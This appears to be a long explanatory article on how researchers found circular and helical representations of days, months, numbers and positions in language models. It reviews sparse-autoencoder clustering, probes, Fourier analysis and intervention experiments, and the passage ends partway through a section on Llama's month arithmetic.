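# Curved and periodic representations found by hand in language models

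## What is a curved representation, and why did researchers expect to find one?

A language model is a neural network that turns every word into a long list of numbers and uses these lists to predict the next piece of a text. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, including what these lists represent. Much of the field's work has assumed that each concept has its own straight direction in the space of possible lists. In a curved representation, the values of a single quantity instead lie along a bent path, which may form a closed loop, with neighbouring values close together.

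Researchers have reported several such paths in language models: circles for the days of the week and the months, a helix for whole numbers, and a rippled curve for the count of characters in a line of text. In each case, people did a good part of the work by choosing a quantity to look for or recognising a familiar shape in a plot. How much they did by hand varies. An automatic grouping step that used no labels produced the calendar circles, and people recognised them only afterwards. It matters in practice how much of this work a procedure could do without hints, because nobody can guess every quantity that a large model represents.

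### Activations, features and the tools for studying them

Most current language models are transformers. Given the prompt "Today is Monday, so tomorrow is", a transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers like because it is small enough to study in detail, each vector has 768 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately, and both add their output to the token's vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. Its value at one token and one layer is an activation, so the activation of "Monday" at layer 7 of GPT-2 small is a point in 768-dimensional space. After the last layer, the model converts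 the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token, and "Tuesday" should score highest.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in its activations, in one dimension or several. The simplest kind is a single direction, which the model adds in varying amounts. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the general form of this idea, the linear representation hypothesis, in which a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of vectors, one per feature. For example, the activation of "Monday" might be the sum of vectors for "name of a weekday", "start of the working week" and "capitalised word", plus whatever the context contributes. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) separates two claims that the hypothesis has historically combined, first that every representation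 lies along a one-dimensional line, and second that an activation is a sum of a few representations. Circular representations are evidence against the first claim but are compatible with the second.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained only on a language model's activations. It learns a large set of directions and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. Its training penalises both reconstruction error and the number of directions used. Each learned direction is called a dictionary feature, as is each direction learned by a crosscoder, a variant that spans several layers. These features have no labels, so a person reads the texts on which one is active and decides what it represents, such as Monday.

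Other tools begin from a concept that the researcher already has in mind. For example, averaging a model's activations at the word "Monday" over many prompts gives the centroid for Monday, and the other days give six more. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, so researchers can use it to plot the seven centroids in two dimensions. A probe is a simple model trained on labelled activations to predict a chosen quantity, such as the day that a token names. A well-known weakness of probes, noted at the start of *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), is that they can extract information that has no bearing on the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore also use interventions, in which they change an activation during a run and check whether the output changes as predicted. If a prompt asks for the day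 after Monday, and replacing the activation at "Monday" with the centroid for Thursday changes the answer to "Friday", the model was using that activation to determine the day. Patching is an intervention in which the new value comes from another run or from a fit.

Most of these steps require a human decision first. For example, researchers must decide that weekdays are worth averaging over before they can compute a centroid for Monday. A prior guess is anything researchers fix before they look: the concept, the inputs, the order of the values, the period after which they repeat, the expected shape, the layer or the token. A label-free method receives activations but no concept values, order or expected shape. Sparse autoencoders are label-free in this sense, although people still choose the layer and the texts and interpret the results.

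### How a quantity can lie on a curve

A model could place the seven weekdays in its activation space in several ways. It could give each day a direction at right angles to the other six. Every pair of days would then be equally far apart, and the geometry would hold no trace of their order. It could instead put all seven on a line, at the points c + k·b, with k = 0 for Monday and k = 6 for Sunday. This takes up a single dimension, but it places Sunday as far from Monday as possible, although the two are adjacent in the week. A circle avoids both problems:

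x(k) = c + r·cos(2πk/7)·u + r·sin(2πk/7)·v

Here c is the centre, r is the radius, and u and v are two perpendicular vectors of length one. With r = 1, Monday is 0.87 from both Tuesday and Sunday, but 1.95 from both Thursday and Friday. All seven points lie in the plane that u and v span, however many dimensions the full space has.

The intrinsic dimension of a shape is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it, which is one for any curve. Its ambient dimension is the number of dimensions of the space it bends through, which is two for the circle. A curve or surface along which the value of one feature varies is called a feature manifold. Calling the weekdays a curve goes slightly beyond the data, because there are only seven points and nothing has yet shown that the model represents anything between them.

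Whole numbers do not come round again as weekdays do, but they have repeating properties, such as the last digit. A curve can combine the two:

h(n) = c + n·a + Σ [cos(2πn/T)·u_T + sin(2πn/T)·v_T]

The sum runs over one or more periods T, and each period has its own pair of directions. With a single period, the curve is an ordinary helix, the shape of a corkscrew. With several, it is a generalized helix, which has one linear component and several circular ones, all determined by the same number n. If the directions are independent, a generalized helix with four periods has ambient dimension nine but intrinsic dimension one.

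A good linear fit shows that a quantity is present in the activations but doesn't establish much about the shape on which it lies. For example, a linear probe that reads along the axis of a helix recovers n perfectly but misses the coils. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar case in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps count of the characters in a line. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect, but the centroids for the different counts lay on a curve that twisted through about six dimensions.

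The terms "multi-dimensional" and "non-linear" have caused some confusion in this literature. An early draft by Engels and colleagues set off a discussion of the difference, and their published version settles on a definition. A weekday circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and non-linear only in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension. We can still write the activation as a sum of contributions from separate features. The weekday's contribution is a point in a plane, which a fixed matrix maps into the full space, rather than a number times a fixed vector. Engels and colleagues also devised a formal test for whether such a feature splits into simpler ones. Gurnee and colleagues point out that every feature also has a strength. If strength counts as a dimension, an ordinary direction becomes a ray, and a curve becomes the set of all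 its scaled copies, shrinking towards the origin. The intrinsic dimension of one given above does not count strength.

### A precedent from vision

Researchers expected to find circles because of a handful of earlier findings, since the hypothesis of straight directions gave them no reason to look for any. The oldest of these findings was about images. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues analyzed InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found units that respond to lines feeding into units that respond to curves. Each curve detector responds to a limited range of orientations, and together the detectors cover the full range. Gurnee and colleagues liken them to the features they found for character counts and to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. In all three cases, separate elements each respond to their own range of values and together cover one continuous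 variable.

The precedent of curve detectors suggested how a curved feature might look to someone who examines a network piece by piece. If a model represented the weekdays on a circle, an SAE might return several dictionary features, each active on one part of the circle, and a researcher who read them one at a time would see several unrelated concepts. The precedent was limited, though, because the orientation of a curve is an angle, so it was periodic before any network processed it. A family of detectors also does not by itself show that later layers treat its members as values of a single variable. For language models, Engels and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Bricken and others that speculated about feature manifolds.

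### Circles in networks that learned modular addition

Addition modulo p works like adding hours on a clock. The numbers return to 0 after p − 1, so 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of such operations. They found that a network could begin to answer unseen problems correctly long after it had memorised its training examples, a delay they named grokking. They also plotted the vectors of the output layer with t-SNE, a method that maps vectors to points in two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. In some of the networks trained on modular addition, the numbers formed a ring in which neighbouring numbers were 8 apart rather than 1.

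Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, examined what changes in a network when the delay ends. They first built a toy model that adds the learned vectors (embeddings) of two numbers and decodes the result. The arrangement of these vectors affects which unseen sums the model gets right. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to the same point as those of 6 and 8, a model that has learned 6 + 8 from its training examples will also answer 5 + 9 correctly without having seen it. Evenly spaced points on a line have this property for ordinary addition, and the toy model learned to arrange its embeddings that way. For modular addition, it learned to arrange them in a circle.

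Liu and colleagues then studied a transformer that adds modulo 53, with a 256-dimensional embedding for each number. Early in training, the network fitted its training examples perfectly but failed on all others, and neither PCA nor t-SNE revealed any structure in the embeddings. When the network reached perfect generalisation, the first two PCA directions showed a circle. For the transformer, the only evidence linking the circle to generalisation is that they appeared together, because Liu and colleagues did not damage the circle to see whether the network failed. They also wrote that "no choice of dimensionality reduction is guaranteed to find any structure". The lack of visible structure early in training may mean that the embeddings had no order, or that PCA was the wrong way to look for it.

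In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported stronger evidence from a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and began to generalise after about 10,000 passes through this training set. The researchers took the number embeddings in order from 0 to 112 and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different frequencies. Only six frequencies were appreciably strong, and later parts of the network used five of them, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The sine and cosine waves of frequency k together place the number a at the angle 2πka/113 on a circle, so the network used five circles at once. The matrix that maps its last hidden layer to its answers had, to a close approximation, ten dimensions, two for each circle.

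The frequencies also help to explain why the ring that Power and colleagues plotted runs in steps of 8. On the circle with k = 14, adding 8 to a number moves its point by 8 × 14 = 112 steps of 1/113 of a turn, which is one step short of a full turn. Each number's nearest neighbours on that circle are therefore the numbers 8 above it and 8 below it. Somebody who drew a line from 0 to 1 to 2 and so on would see a dense star, and might not notice that the points were in any order.

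Nanda and colleagues then found that performance fell to chance when they removed the five key frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed the other 95 per cent of frequencies. They concluded that the network adds by combining rotations, an algorithm that later authors called the Clock. The evidence that this small network uses the circles to add is about as strong as evidence of this kind gets.

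However, the researchers had a lot of help from the setup. The task is periodic, its period is the modulus they chose, and every token the network processed was a number or an equals sign. They also supplied the order from 0 to 112 along which they took the Fourier transform. The network was given none of this information. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) stresses that the network trains only on class labels, which don't indicate that 5 is next to 6. The network still learns a circle, which is a real finding about learning, but the circle mirrors a structure that people had put into the data.

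Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, call Fourier transforms "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task". Networks also learn modular multiplication, but the usual Fourier transform finds strength at every frequency in their embeddings, and researchers had taken this as a sign of a different and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the result to the transform, which takes the numbers in the wrong order for multiplication. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which the list repeats. If one numbers the places in this list from 0, multiplying two numbers means adding their places. The number 3 is at place 1, 2 is at place 2, and their product, 6, is at place 3. When the analysis uses this order, a few frequencies account for the embedding, as in modular addition.

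Researchers can detect a loop with less knowledge than this. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) applies persistent homology, which finds loops in a cloud of points from the distances between them, to a transformer that adds modulo 197. A coherent one-dimensional structure emerges in the embeddings as the network begins to generalise. The researcher does not need to know an order or a period in advance, but must still supply 197 embeddings that all belong to one concept, and nobody has sorted a language model's activations by concept.

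The circles found in toy networks therefore left open whether large language models would learn them too. A circle suits a network trained only to compute one periodic sum, but a language model learns about weekdays and numbers among many thousands of other things and could simply memorise facts about them. Results varied even among toy networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which one-layer perceptrons used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, one-layer transformers used far fewer, and different training settings produced different mechanisms for the same sum.

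### Hints from language models

The first clear periodic curve in a real language model appeared unexpectedly in GPT-2's position vectors. GPT-2 has no built-in representation of word order, so it adds to each token's vector one of 1,024 learned vectors that stand for positions in the prompt. An engineer might have used one of the 768 entries for a plain count, which would put all the positions on a line. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, applied PCA to the position vectors of GPT-2 small and found that three dimensions held 90 per cent of their variance, and that the positions formed a helix in those dimensions. The same plot gave a clear helix for eight of the nine versions of GPT-2 he tried, all except the largest OpenAI version. Yedidia left out the first position as an outlier, and in OpenAI's versions the earliest positions strayed from the helix,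 so he dropped the first hundred.

This finding depended on less prior information than the toy circles did. The table's row numbers supplied the order, but nobody had given the model or the analyst a period in advance. Yedidia could not explain why GPT-2 would use a helix, and he thought the resemblance to the modular-addition networks might be a coincidence.

The position helix also differs from a representation of a concept in a text, because it is a property of a table of parameters that is the same for every prompt, not of something the model works out from what it reads. Engels and colleagues distinguish it from their own circles for this reason, noting that the position vectors are specific to tokenization and separate from the rest of the model's parameters. Gibson (2025) observes that modern models no longer add position vectors in this way, so the helix does not carry over directly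 to newer systems.

Hanna and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small handles years in a text. They prompted it with text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and found that it assigned, on average, 81.7 percentage points more probability to end years after the start year than to the rest. By patching one path through the network at a time, they located the attention heads that bring the start year to the end of the prompt and the MLPs that use it. They then applied PCA to the activations entering those MLPs for 97 prompts, one for each start year from 02 to 98. The points ran clockwise around the plot in order of year. The output of a relevant attention head had the same arrangement, but the output of an irrelevant head did not. Engels and colleagues later described the arrangement as a U-shape, a curve that does not close into a loop.

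Here the researchers chose the task, the prompt template and the range of years, and used patching experiments to choose which layers to plot, but they had not guessed the shape in advance. They lacked evidence that the model used the curve. When Hanna and colleagues removed the dimensions that PCA had found, the model's performance hardly changed. When they instead erased all linearly readable information about the year from the attention heads' output, the probability difference fell only from 81.7 to 64.7 points. Either the model keeps further copies of the year in some other form, or the curve has little to do with how the model compares numbers. The experiments do not show which explanation is correct, and they cover only one family of prompts in one small model.

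In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) started from behaviour, looking for attention heads that turn an item in an ordered list into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". They found such heads in models with 31 million to at least 12 billion parameters, and studied the best one in Pythia-1.4B, an open research model. The vector entering this head splits roughly into two parts, one for the list and one for the position in it. When they combined the position from the Roman numeral III with the list from "Monday", the result decoded to "Wednesday".

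They trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors of tokens from such lists to see what the place part contained. For each number, they then identified the dictionary feature that mattered most for producing its successor. Numbers with the same last digit tended to share this feature (58.5 per cent of them did, on average), and from this the team defined ten features, one for each remainder after division by 10. The feature for remainder 2 is present in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "second", "twelve" and "February". A probe trained on numerals alone to predict the remainder learned similar directions and gave the right remainder for 94 of 102 items from the other lists, so the pattern is unlikely to be an artefact of the autoencoder.

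Gould and colleagues had found periodic structure in a language model trained on ordinary text, in a representation that the model demonstrably used. They chose the ordered lists and sorted the results by last digit, but they did not instruct the autoencoder to look for a period of ten. Periodic structure need not be circular, however. The ten directions they described could be at right angles to one another, which would put the remainder 3 exactly as far from 4 as from 8, or they could lie on a circle, with 3 next to 4. The team did not report which.

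The researchers tested whether they could steer the model using the features for remainders modulo 10. Starting from "fifth", they subtracted the feature for 5 and added the feature for 7, and the head then favoured "eighth", as it should after "seventh". When the new remainder was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers from 20 to 29 and in 53 per cent for the months. Edits towards smaller remainders mostly failed, because the head favours later items regardless of the features. The edits could not steer the head at all on letters or days of the week. A code for remainders modulo 10 has no obvious way to lead from Sunday, the seventh day, back to Monday, the first.

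## How were the circles of days and months found?

Gould and colleagues had chosen to study ordered lists, so they could sort their dictionary features by last digit. Engels and colleagues started without a concept in mind. They automatically grouped the directions of a sparse autoencoder, plotted the part of the activations that each group accounts for, and looked through the plots for shapes that need more than one dimension. They inspected about 2,500 groups and found circles for the days of the week and the months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They also studied these two concepts with labelled prompts to test whether models use the circles.

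### Why one circle produces many similar directions

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation x as a sum:

x ≈ b + Σ a_i·d_i

Here b is a fixed offset, which some versions leave out, and the d_i are the learned directions. The number a_i is the activity of dictionary feature i and is never negative. For GPT-2 small, the team used autoencoders that Joseph Bloom had released in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024). The typical number of active dictionary features per token ranged from 5 in the first autoencoder to 70 in the ninth, so the day of the week may be one contribution among dozens.

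Two directions are enough to span a circle's plane, but training favours many directions per circle if the autoencoder has them available. Engels and colleagues tested this on artificial data, with points spread evenly around a single circle. When they allowed the autoencoder only two directions, it had to use both on every point. It also needed the offset, because two directions in non-negative amounts can reach only the wedge between them. When they allowed ten, the directions spread out around the circle, and only some were active on each point. The sparsity loss, which penalises activity, was 1.93 with two directions but 1.27 and 1.28 in two runs with ten.

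When points fill a circle evenly, a set of ten directions works no better than the same set rotated by a few degrees, so the individual directions mean little. Weekdays and months are different because they take separate values. *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, a later note from the same line of work, reports that the directions of an ordinary autoencoder for layer 7 of GPT-2 seemed to point to clusters of individual months.

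Such directions can be grouped by the angles between them. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions: 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If the directions for the seven days were evenly spaced in a plane, neighbours would be about 51 degrees apart, with a similarity of 0.62. Linking every pair with a similarity above 0.5, and treating all connected directions as one cluster, would then group all seven days together. Monday and Thursday would have a similarity of −0.90, but they would still be connected through Tuesday and Wednesday.

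To check the idea, the team placed two circles in planes at right angles to each other in a ten-dimensional space, and drew each data point from one circle or the other. They trained an autoencoder with 64 directions on these points. The directions that remained in use aligned almost exactly with one plane or the other, and clustering separated the two groups without error. This was an easy test, since no data point combined the two circles and the team told the clustering algorithm to return two clusters.

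The method also depends on what Engels and colleagues call the multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis. This is the assumption that a language model's activations are sums of features, each with its own subspace of a few dimensions, nearly perpendicular to all the others. If two unrelated features had overlapping subspaces, clustering by angle could merge them.

### From clusters to plots

Bloom's autoencoder for layer 7 of GPT-2 small had roughly 25,000 dictionary features. Engels and colleagues divided them into 1,000 clusters with spectral clustering, a method that splits a network of similarities into a chosen number of groups. For Mistral 7B they trained their own autoencoders, each with 65,536 dictionary features, on over a billion tokens of text. Spectral clustering was difficult to run at that size, so they linked each dictionary feature to the two most similar ones, discarded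 links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. At layer 8 this gave roughly 2,700 clusters, the largest with about 1,000 members.

The choice of 0.5 as the threshold affects which clusters are found. The team varied it and found that a low threshold merged the days into one giant cluster, while a high one broke their cluster apart. The days formed a recognisable cluster at values in between, a range the team judged reasonably stable. But they measured success by overlap with the days cluster they had already found. Someone searching for an unknown shape would have no such reference for setting the threshold.

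The next step isolates what a cluster represents. For a cluster C, the team ran the autoencoder on a large set of activations and kept only the terms that belong to C:

x_C = Σ a_i·d_i, summed over the dictionary features i in C

The partial reconstruction x_C leaves out whatever the dictionary features outside the cluster account for. At the word "Monday", for example, the full activation also reflects the grammar and topic of the sentence. The team ignored any token on which no feature in the cluster was active, then applied PCA to the remaining reconstructions and coloured each point by its token.

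Engels and colleagues looked at about 500 of the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters in this way, using the first four components, and about 2,000 of the Mistral clusters. They picked out three clusters in GPT-2. One contained the days of the week and another the months, each arranged in a ring in calendar order. The third contained the years of the twentieth century. Years are a less obvious case for a ring, since 1999 is followed by 2000 rather than 1900, and they did not test whether a model uses it.

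The circles of days and months also appeared in Mistral 7B. The plots included some words other than the names of days and months. "Weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and seasons lay among the months, with "winter" between December and January. The remaining points clustered at the corners of a heptagon for the days and a dodecagon for the months, with none between the corners.

The order of the points is the most convincing part of the finding. Jake Mendel argued this in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), noting that similar directions for the days, or even a shared subspace, would be much less interesting. The usual account of superposition, in which a model stores many features in nearly perpendicular directions, doesn't explain why Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. Chance is also a poor explanation, because seven items can be arranged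 around a ring in 360 different orders, and twelve items in almost 20 million, ignoring the starting point and direction. Even a search through thousands of plots would be very unlikely to produce the months in calendar order by luck.

### Why the circle appears in the second and third components

A person who plotted only the first two components of each cluster could easily have missed the circles. The days and months show up best in components 2 and 3, and the years in components 3 and 4. According to Engels and colleagues, the first component usually encodes intensity, or how strongly the feature is present. With s for this strength, one can write the partial reconstruction for day k as

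x_C = s·(p·w + q·[cos(2πk/7)·u + sin(2πk/7)·v])

The vectors u and v span the plane of the circle, w is a direction perpendicular to that plane, and p and q are constants. The scaled copies of the seven points form rays on a cone with w as its axis. If the activations vary most in strength, the first PCA component follows this axis. A plot of the next two components then shows the cone from above, with strong activations further from the centre than weak ones.

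Chris Olah described this geometry in a July 2024 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. He argued that if scaling a point on a feature manifold changes only the feature's intensity, then points with different meanings must lie at different angles.

Which components contain the circle also depends on the data. *Negative Results on Group SAEs* collected sentences that ended in the name of a month and kept only the 25 dictionary features most active on them. The months again formed a circle, but in components 3 and 4. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) applied PCA directly to Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the weekday token, using prompts that combined a time with a day, as in "It was {time} on {day}." The first component mostly encoded the time, and the days formed a ring in the second and third. A search therefore cannot rely on a fixed pair of components.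 For each cluster, Engels and colleagues chose the pair that showed the circle most clearly.

### A definition that excludes false finds

A two-dimensional plot of a cluster doesn't show that the model has a two-dimensional feature, because two ordinary one-dimensional features will also fill a plane if one plots them together. Engels and colleagues therefore wrote a definition of a feature that one cannot split. They treat a feature f as a function that assigns a vector to each input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation R and shift c turn it into two parts,

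R·f + c = (a, b)

whose joint distribution p(a, b) has at least one of two properties. If neither holds for any rotation and shift, the feature is irreducible.

One property is separability, which means that the parts are statistically independent:

p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b)

The team uses latitude and longitude as an example of separable features. Any mention of a place may activate both, but knowing one coordinate is little help in predicting the other, so it makes sense to count them as two features. A circle is not separable, because its two coordinates depend on each other however the axes are rotated. If the radius is 1 and the horizontal coordinate is 1, for example, the vertical coordinate has to be 0.

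The other property is being a mixture, in which the feature consists of alternatives that never occur together:

p(a, b) = w·p₁(a)·δ(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b)

The term δ(b) places a fraction w of the cases (0 < w < 1) exactly at b = 0, and the two terms must not overlap. For example, if a model gives each dog breed its own direction, the coordinate for "poodle" is zero for every other breed, so most of the points lie in a space with one fewer dimension. This condition excludes clusters that are just collections of related one-dimensional features.

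Real activations rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so the team replaced them with two scores. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one part reveals about the other, and the minimum runs over all rotations. In practice the team tried 1,000 angles for each two-dimensional plot, sorted the points into a 40-by-40 grid, and calculated the mutual information from the counts. A high value means that the coordinates remain dependent however one turns the plot.

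The ε-mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²])

where the maximum runs over all vectors v and constants c. In a two-dimensional plot, the equation v·f + c = 0 describes a line. The index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around any such line, and the team set ε to 0.1, which makes the band's half-width a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from the line. A low value means that the points are spread over the plane.

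Strictly applied, the definition would reject a perfect weekday circle. If every mention of a given day produced exactly the same point, a line could pass through two of the seven points and miss the other five, so the distribution would be a mixture. With the softened index, seven equally common points on a regular heptagon score 2/7, or about 0.29.

The days cluster scored 0.475 for mixture and 0.951 bits for separability in the plane of components 2 and 3. Engels and colleagues also ran both tests on artificial data. An irreducible distribution scored 0.18 and 2.68 bits, and a reducible one scored 0.64 and 0.37 bits, so the days fall between them. For another artificial distribution, the team took a mixture index of 0.26 as a sign of a mixture, though the days scored well above that. The tests have no fixed pass mark, and the argument for the days cluster is that it scores better than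 typical clusters from the same autoencoder.

Both scores are also purely statistical, so a high score is no evidence that the model uses the shape. The team considered a definition based on interventions, under which a representation is reducible if the model's computation treats its parts separately. They rejected it because it requires a specific set of prompts and so cannot guide a search without labels.

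### How much of the search was automatic

Engels and colleagues wrote on their conference poster that they use sparse autoencoders "to automatically find multi-d features". The clustering was automatic, as it was given no concept, order or period to look for, but the researchers recognized the relevant clusters by hand. In the paper, they describe the three GPT-2 clusters as ones "which we had manually identified" and report the scores as a check on that choice.

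To rank all 1,000 clusters, they averaged each index over up to four planes (components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on) and multiplied S by 1 − M. They also tried sorting the clusters by each index separately and scoring each cluster by the better of its two positions.

| Cluster in GPT-2 small, layer 7 | Components that show the ring | Rank by product of the scores | Rank by better position |
|---|---|---|---|
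| Days of the week | 2 and 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Months | 2 and 3 | 28 | 105 |
| Years of the twentieth century | 3 and 4 | 15 | 12 |

With the ranking by product, a person could have found all three after looking at 28 plots instead of about 500. But the ranking depends heavily on the formula, since the months drop from 28th to 105th under an alternative that seems just as reasonable. The team also tested the ranking only on clusters that people had already recognised, so the test cannot show whether the scores would find a real structure that nobody can identify in a plot.

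Eight clusters scored higher than the cluster for days, and it is unclear what most of the high-scoring clusters represent. Engels and colleagues coloured the plots of the top clusters by the current token and by the next one. For a cluster around the word "such" and another around "B", the points seemed to group partly by the next token. The team suggested that these clusters might hold information about the model's predictions, but did not test this.

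They were puzzled that, after about 2,000 plots from Mistral 7B, only the days and months struck them as both interesting and clearly irreducible. They listed four possible reasons: they may have failed to interpret some of the high-scoring clusters, most such features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may not be many to find. Their results don't show which of these explanations are correct. The second is plausible because the plots and the scores both use two-dimensional views, in which a curve that bends through six dimensions could look like a tangle. They expected the clustering to improve a lot if it also used how often two dictionary features are active together.

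### The labelled route

For their experiments on behaviour, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts that require calendar arithmetic, such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Combining seven days with seven durations gave 49 prompts, and a similar template for months gave 144. GPT-2 could not do these tasks, so the team used Mistral 7B and Meta's open model Llama 3 8B. They took the activations at the token for the day or month and applied PCA without an autoencoder. At many layers, but not all, the activations formed a ring when plotted on the first two components.

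Finding a ring this way is easier than finding one in ordinary text. Every prompt has the same wording apart from the day and the duration, so little else can vary. The researchers also knew which token to examine and which colours to look for. But they didn't give PCA the order of the days, so a ring in calendar order is still evidence about the model.

The team then built a circular probe, which learns to read a position on a circle from an activation. They numbered the days from 0 to 6 and gave each number α a target point:

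circle(α) = [cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)]

For months, α runs from 0 to 11 and 12 replaces 7. With W for the matrix that reduces an activation x to its first five principal components, the probe is the 2-by-5 matrix P that minimises

Σ ‖P·W·x − circle(α)‖²

over the prompts. The researchers supplied almost everything here: the concept, the prompts, the token, the layer, the order of the values, the period and the shape. The probe had to learn only which combination of the five components best matches the circle they had specified.

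A linear probe that fits the circular targets well would be weak evidence that the model uses a circular arrangement. Suppose a model placed the seven days at right angles to one another. After subtracting their average, the seven points span six dimensions. If PCA kept an arbitrary five of these, a linear probe could still explain five sixths of the variance in the circular targets on average, and it would do equally well with the days shuffled. With twelve months, the share would be five elevenths. Engels and colleagues reduced the activations to five components to avoid overfitting, which limits this problem but does not remove it for the days. The PCA plots are better evidence of the shape, and the probe is mainly useful for changing a point's position on a circle.

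The team also used labels to find a circle that PCA alone had missed. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the main components showed no clear pattern for the answer day. The team fitted a regression that predicted Mistral's layer 25 activations from the starting day and the duration, subtracted its predictions, and applied PCA to what was left. The answer days then formed a very clear circle, which information about the starting day and the duration had obscured. The team needed to know both to remove that information.

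The labelled and unlabelled results agree in one important case. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, activations from the weekday prompts also formed a circle when the team projected them onto the plane found by clustering. The autoencoder used to find that plane was trained on a broad mix of text, so the circle is not specific to the arithmetic template. Finding the circle in this plane also let the team fit a circular probe there and use it, alongside the probe from PCA, to intervene on the model's representation of the day.

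## Does the model use the circle of days, and does anything lie between the days?

A model can arrange the days in a circle without using the circle for anything. GPT-2's activations contain circles for both days and months, but when Engels and colleagues gave it their calendar problems, it answered 8 of the 49 weekday problems and 10 of the 144 month problems correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. Mistral 7B solved 31 weekday problems and 125 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. Both of these models fail at the same sums in plain notation, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)", which suggests that they don't solve the calendar problems through a general ability to add modulo 7 or 12.

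### Moving the day around the circle

Suppose the prompt is "Two days from Monday is", and the researchers want the model to answer as if the day were Thursday. They replace the activation at the token "Monday" with

x* = x̄ + Wᵀ·P⁺·(circle(3) − P·W·x̄)

Here x̄ is the average activation at that token over all the prompts, and W and P are, as before, the reduction to five principal components and the circular probe. The pseudoinverse P⁺ maps a position in the plane of the circle back to an activation, and 3 is the number for Thursday. The new activation is therefore the average one, except that its position in that plane is Thursday's. If the model gets the day from this plane, its answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

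The team set the rest of the activation to its average because a second copy of "Monday" there could have counteracted a change to the circle alone. Any shift in the answer towards Saturday then has to come from the circle's two coordinates. This tests whether the circle is enough to convey the day, but not whether the model would fail without it.

Engels and colleagues repeated the edit for each of the 49 weekday problems with each of the six other days, and for each of the 144 month problems with each of the eleven other months. They measured the logit difference, the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a negative value means the edit worked. In the early layers, setting the point on the circle was almost as effective as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that contained the new day or month. The effect was clearest for weekdays. It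 faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token, because changing the original token after that has little effect on the answer.

The edit also usually worked better than patching all five principal components. That comparison is biased towards the circle, though, because patching the five components left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any other copies of the original day.

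The team then tried positions off the circle. At layer 5 of Mistral 7B, they moved the point through 100 angles at radii from zero to twice that of the circle, and recorded which day scored highest at each position. They concluded from the resulting maps that Mistral encodes the day in the angle. The maps record only which of the seven days scored highest, so they can't show whether an angle halfway between Monday and Tuesday has a meaning of its own.

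Engels and colleagues also made the edits in the plane they had found by clustering an autoencoder's directions. For this plane, they needed labels only to learn which angle corresponds to which day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average logit difference was −2.01 with the autoencoder's plane and −2.58 with the ordinary probe, or odds of roughly 7 to 1 and 13 to 1 in favour of the new answer.

The ranking reversed when the team applied what they had fitted at layer 8 to layer 6. The ordinary probe no longer had any effect, with a logit difference of 0.029, while the autoencoder's plane gave −2.32. Nearby layers should represent the day similarly, so a method that has found the plane the model itself uses should still work two layers away. The ordinary probe may have relied partly on directions that happened to match the circle in 49 similar prompts at one layer. This result favours the label-free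 step, although it comes from one concept in one model.

### Llama adds the months in base 10

These interventions show where the models get the day from, but not how they add two days to it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B rotates the point, as small networks trained on modular addition do, and concluded that it uses ordinary addition instead. Asked "What month is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

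The model's mistakes give a first indication of whether it uses the circle. A model that rotates should add four months to November as accurately as to January, because the rotation is the same. Feucht and colleagues numbered the months from January and the weekdays from Monday, and sorted the problems by the sum the model would need to compute. They also included a task with the hours of the day.

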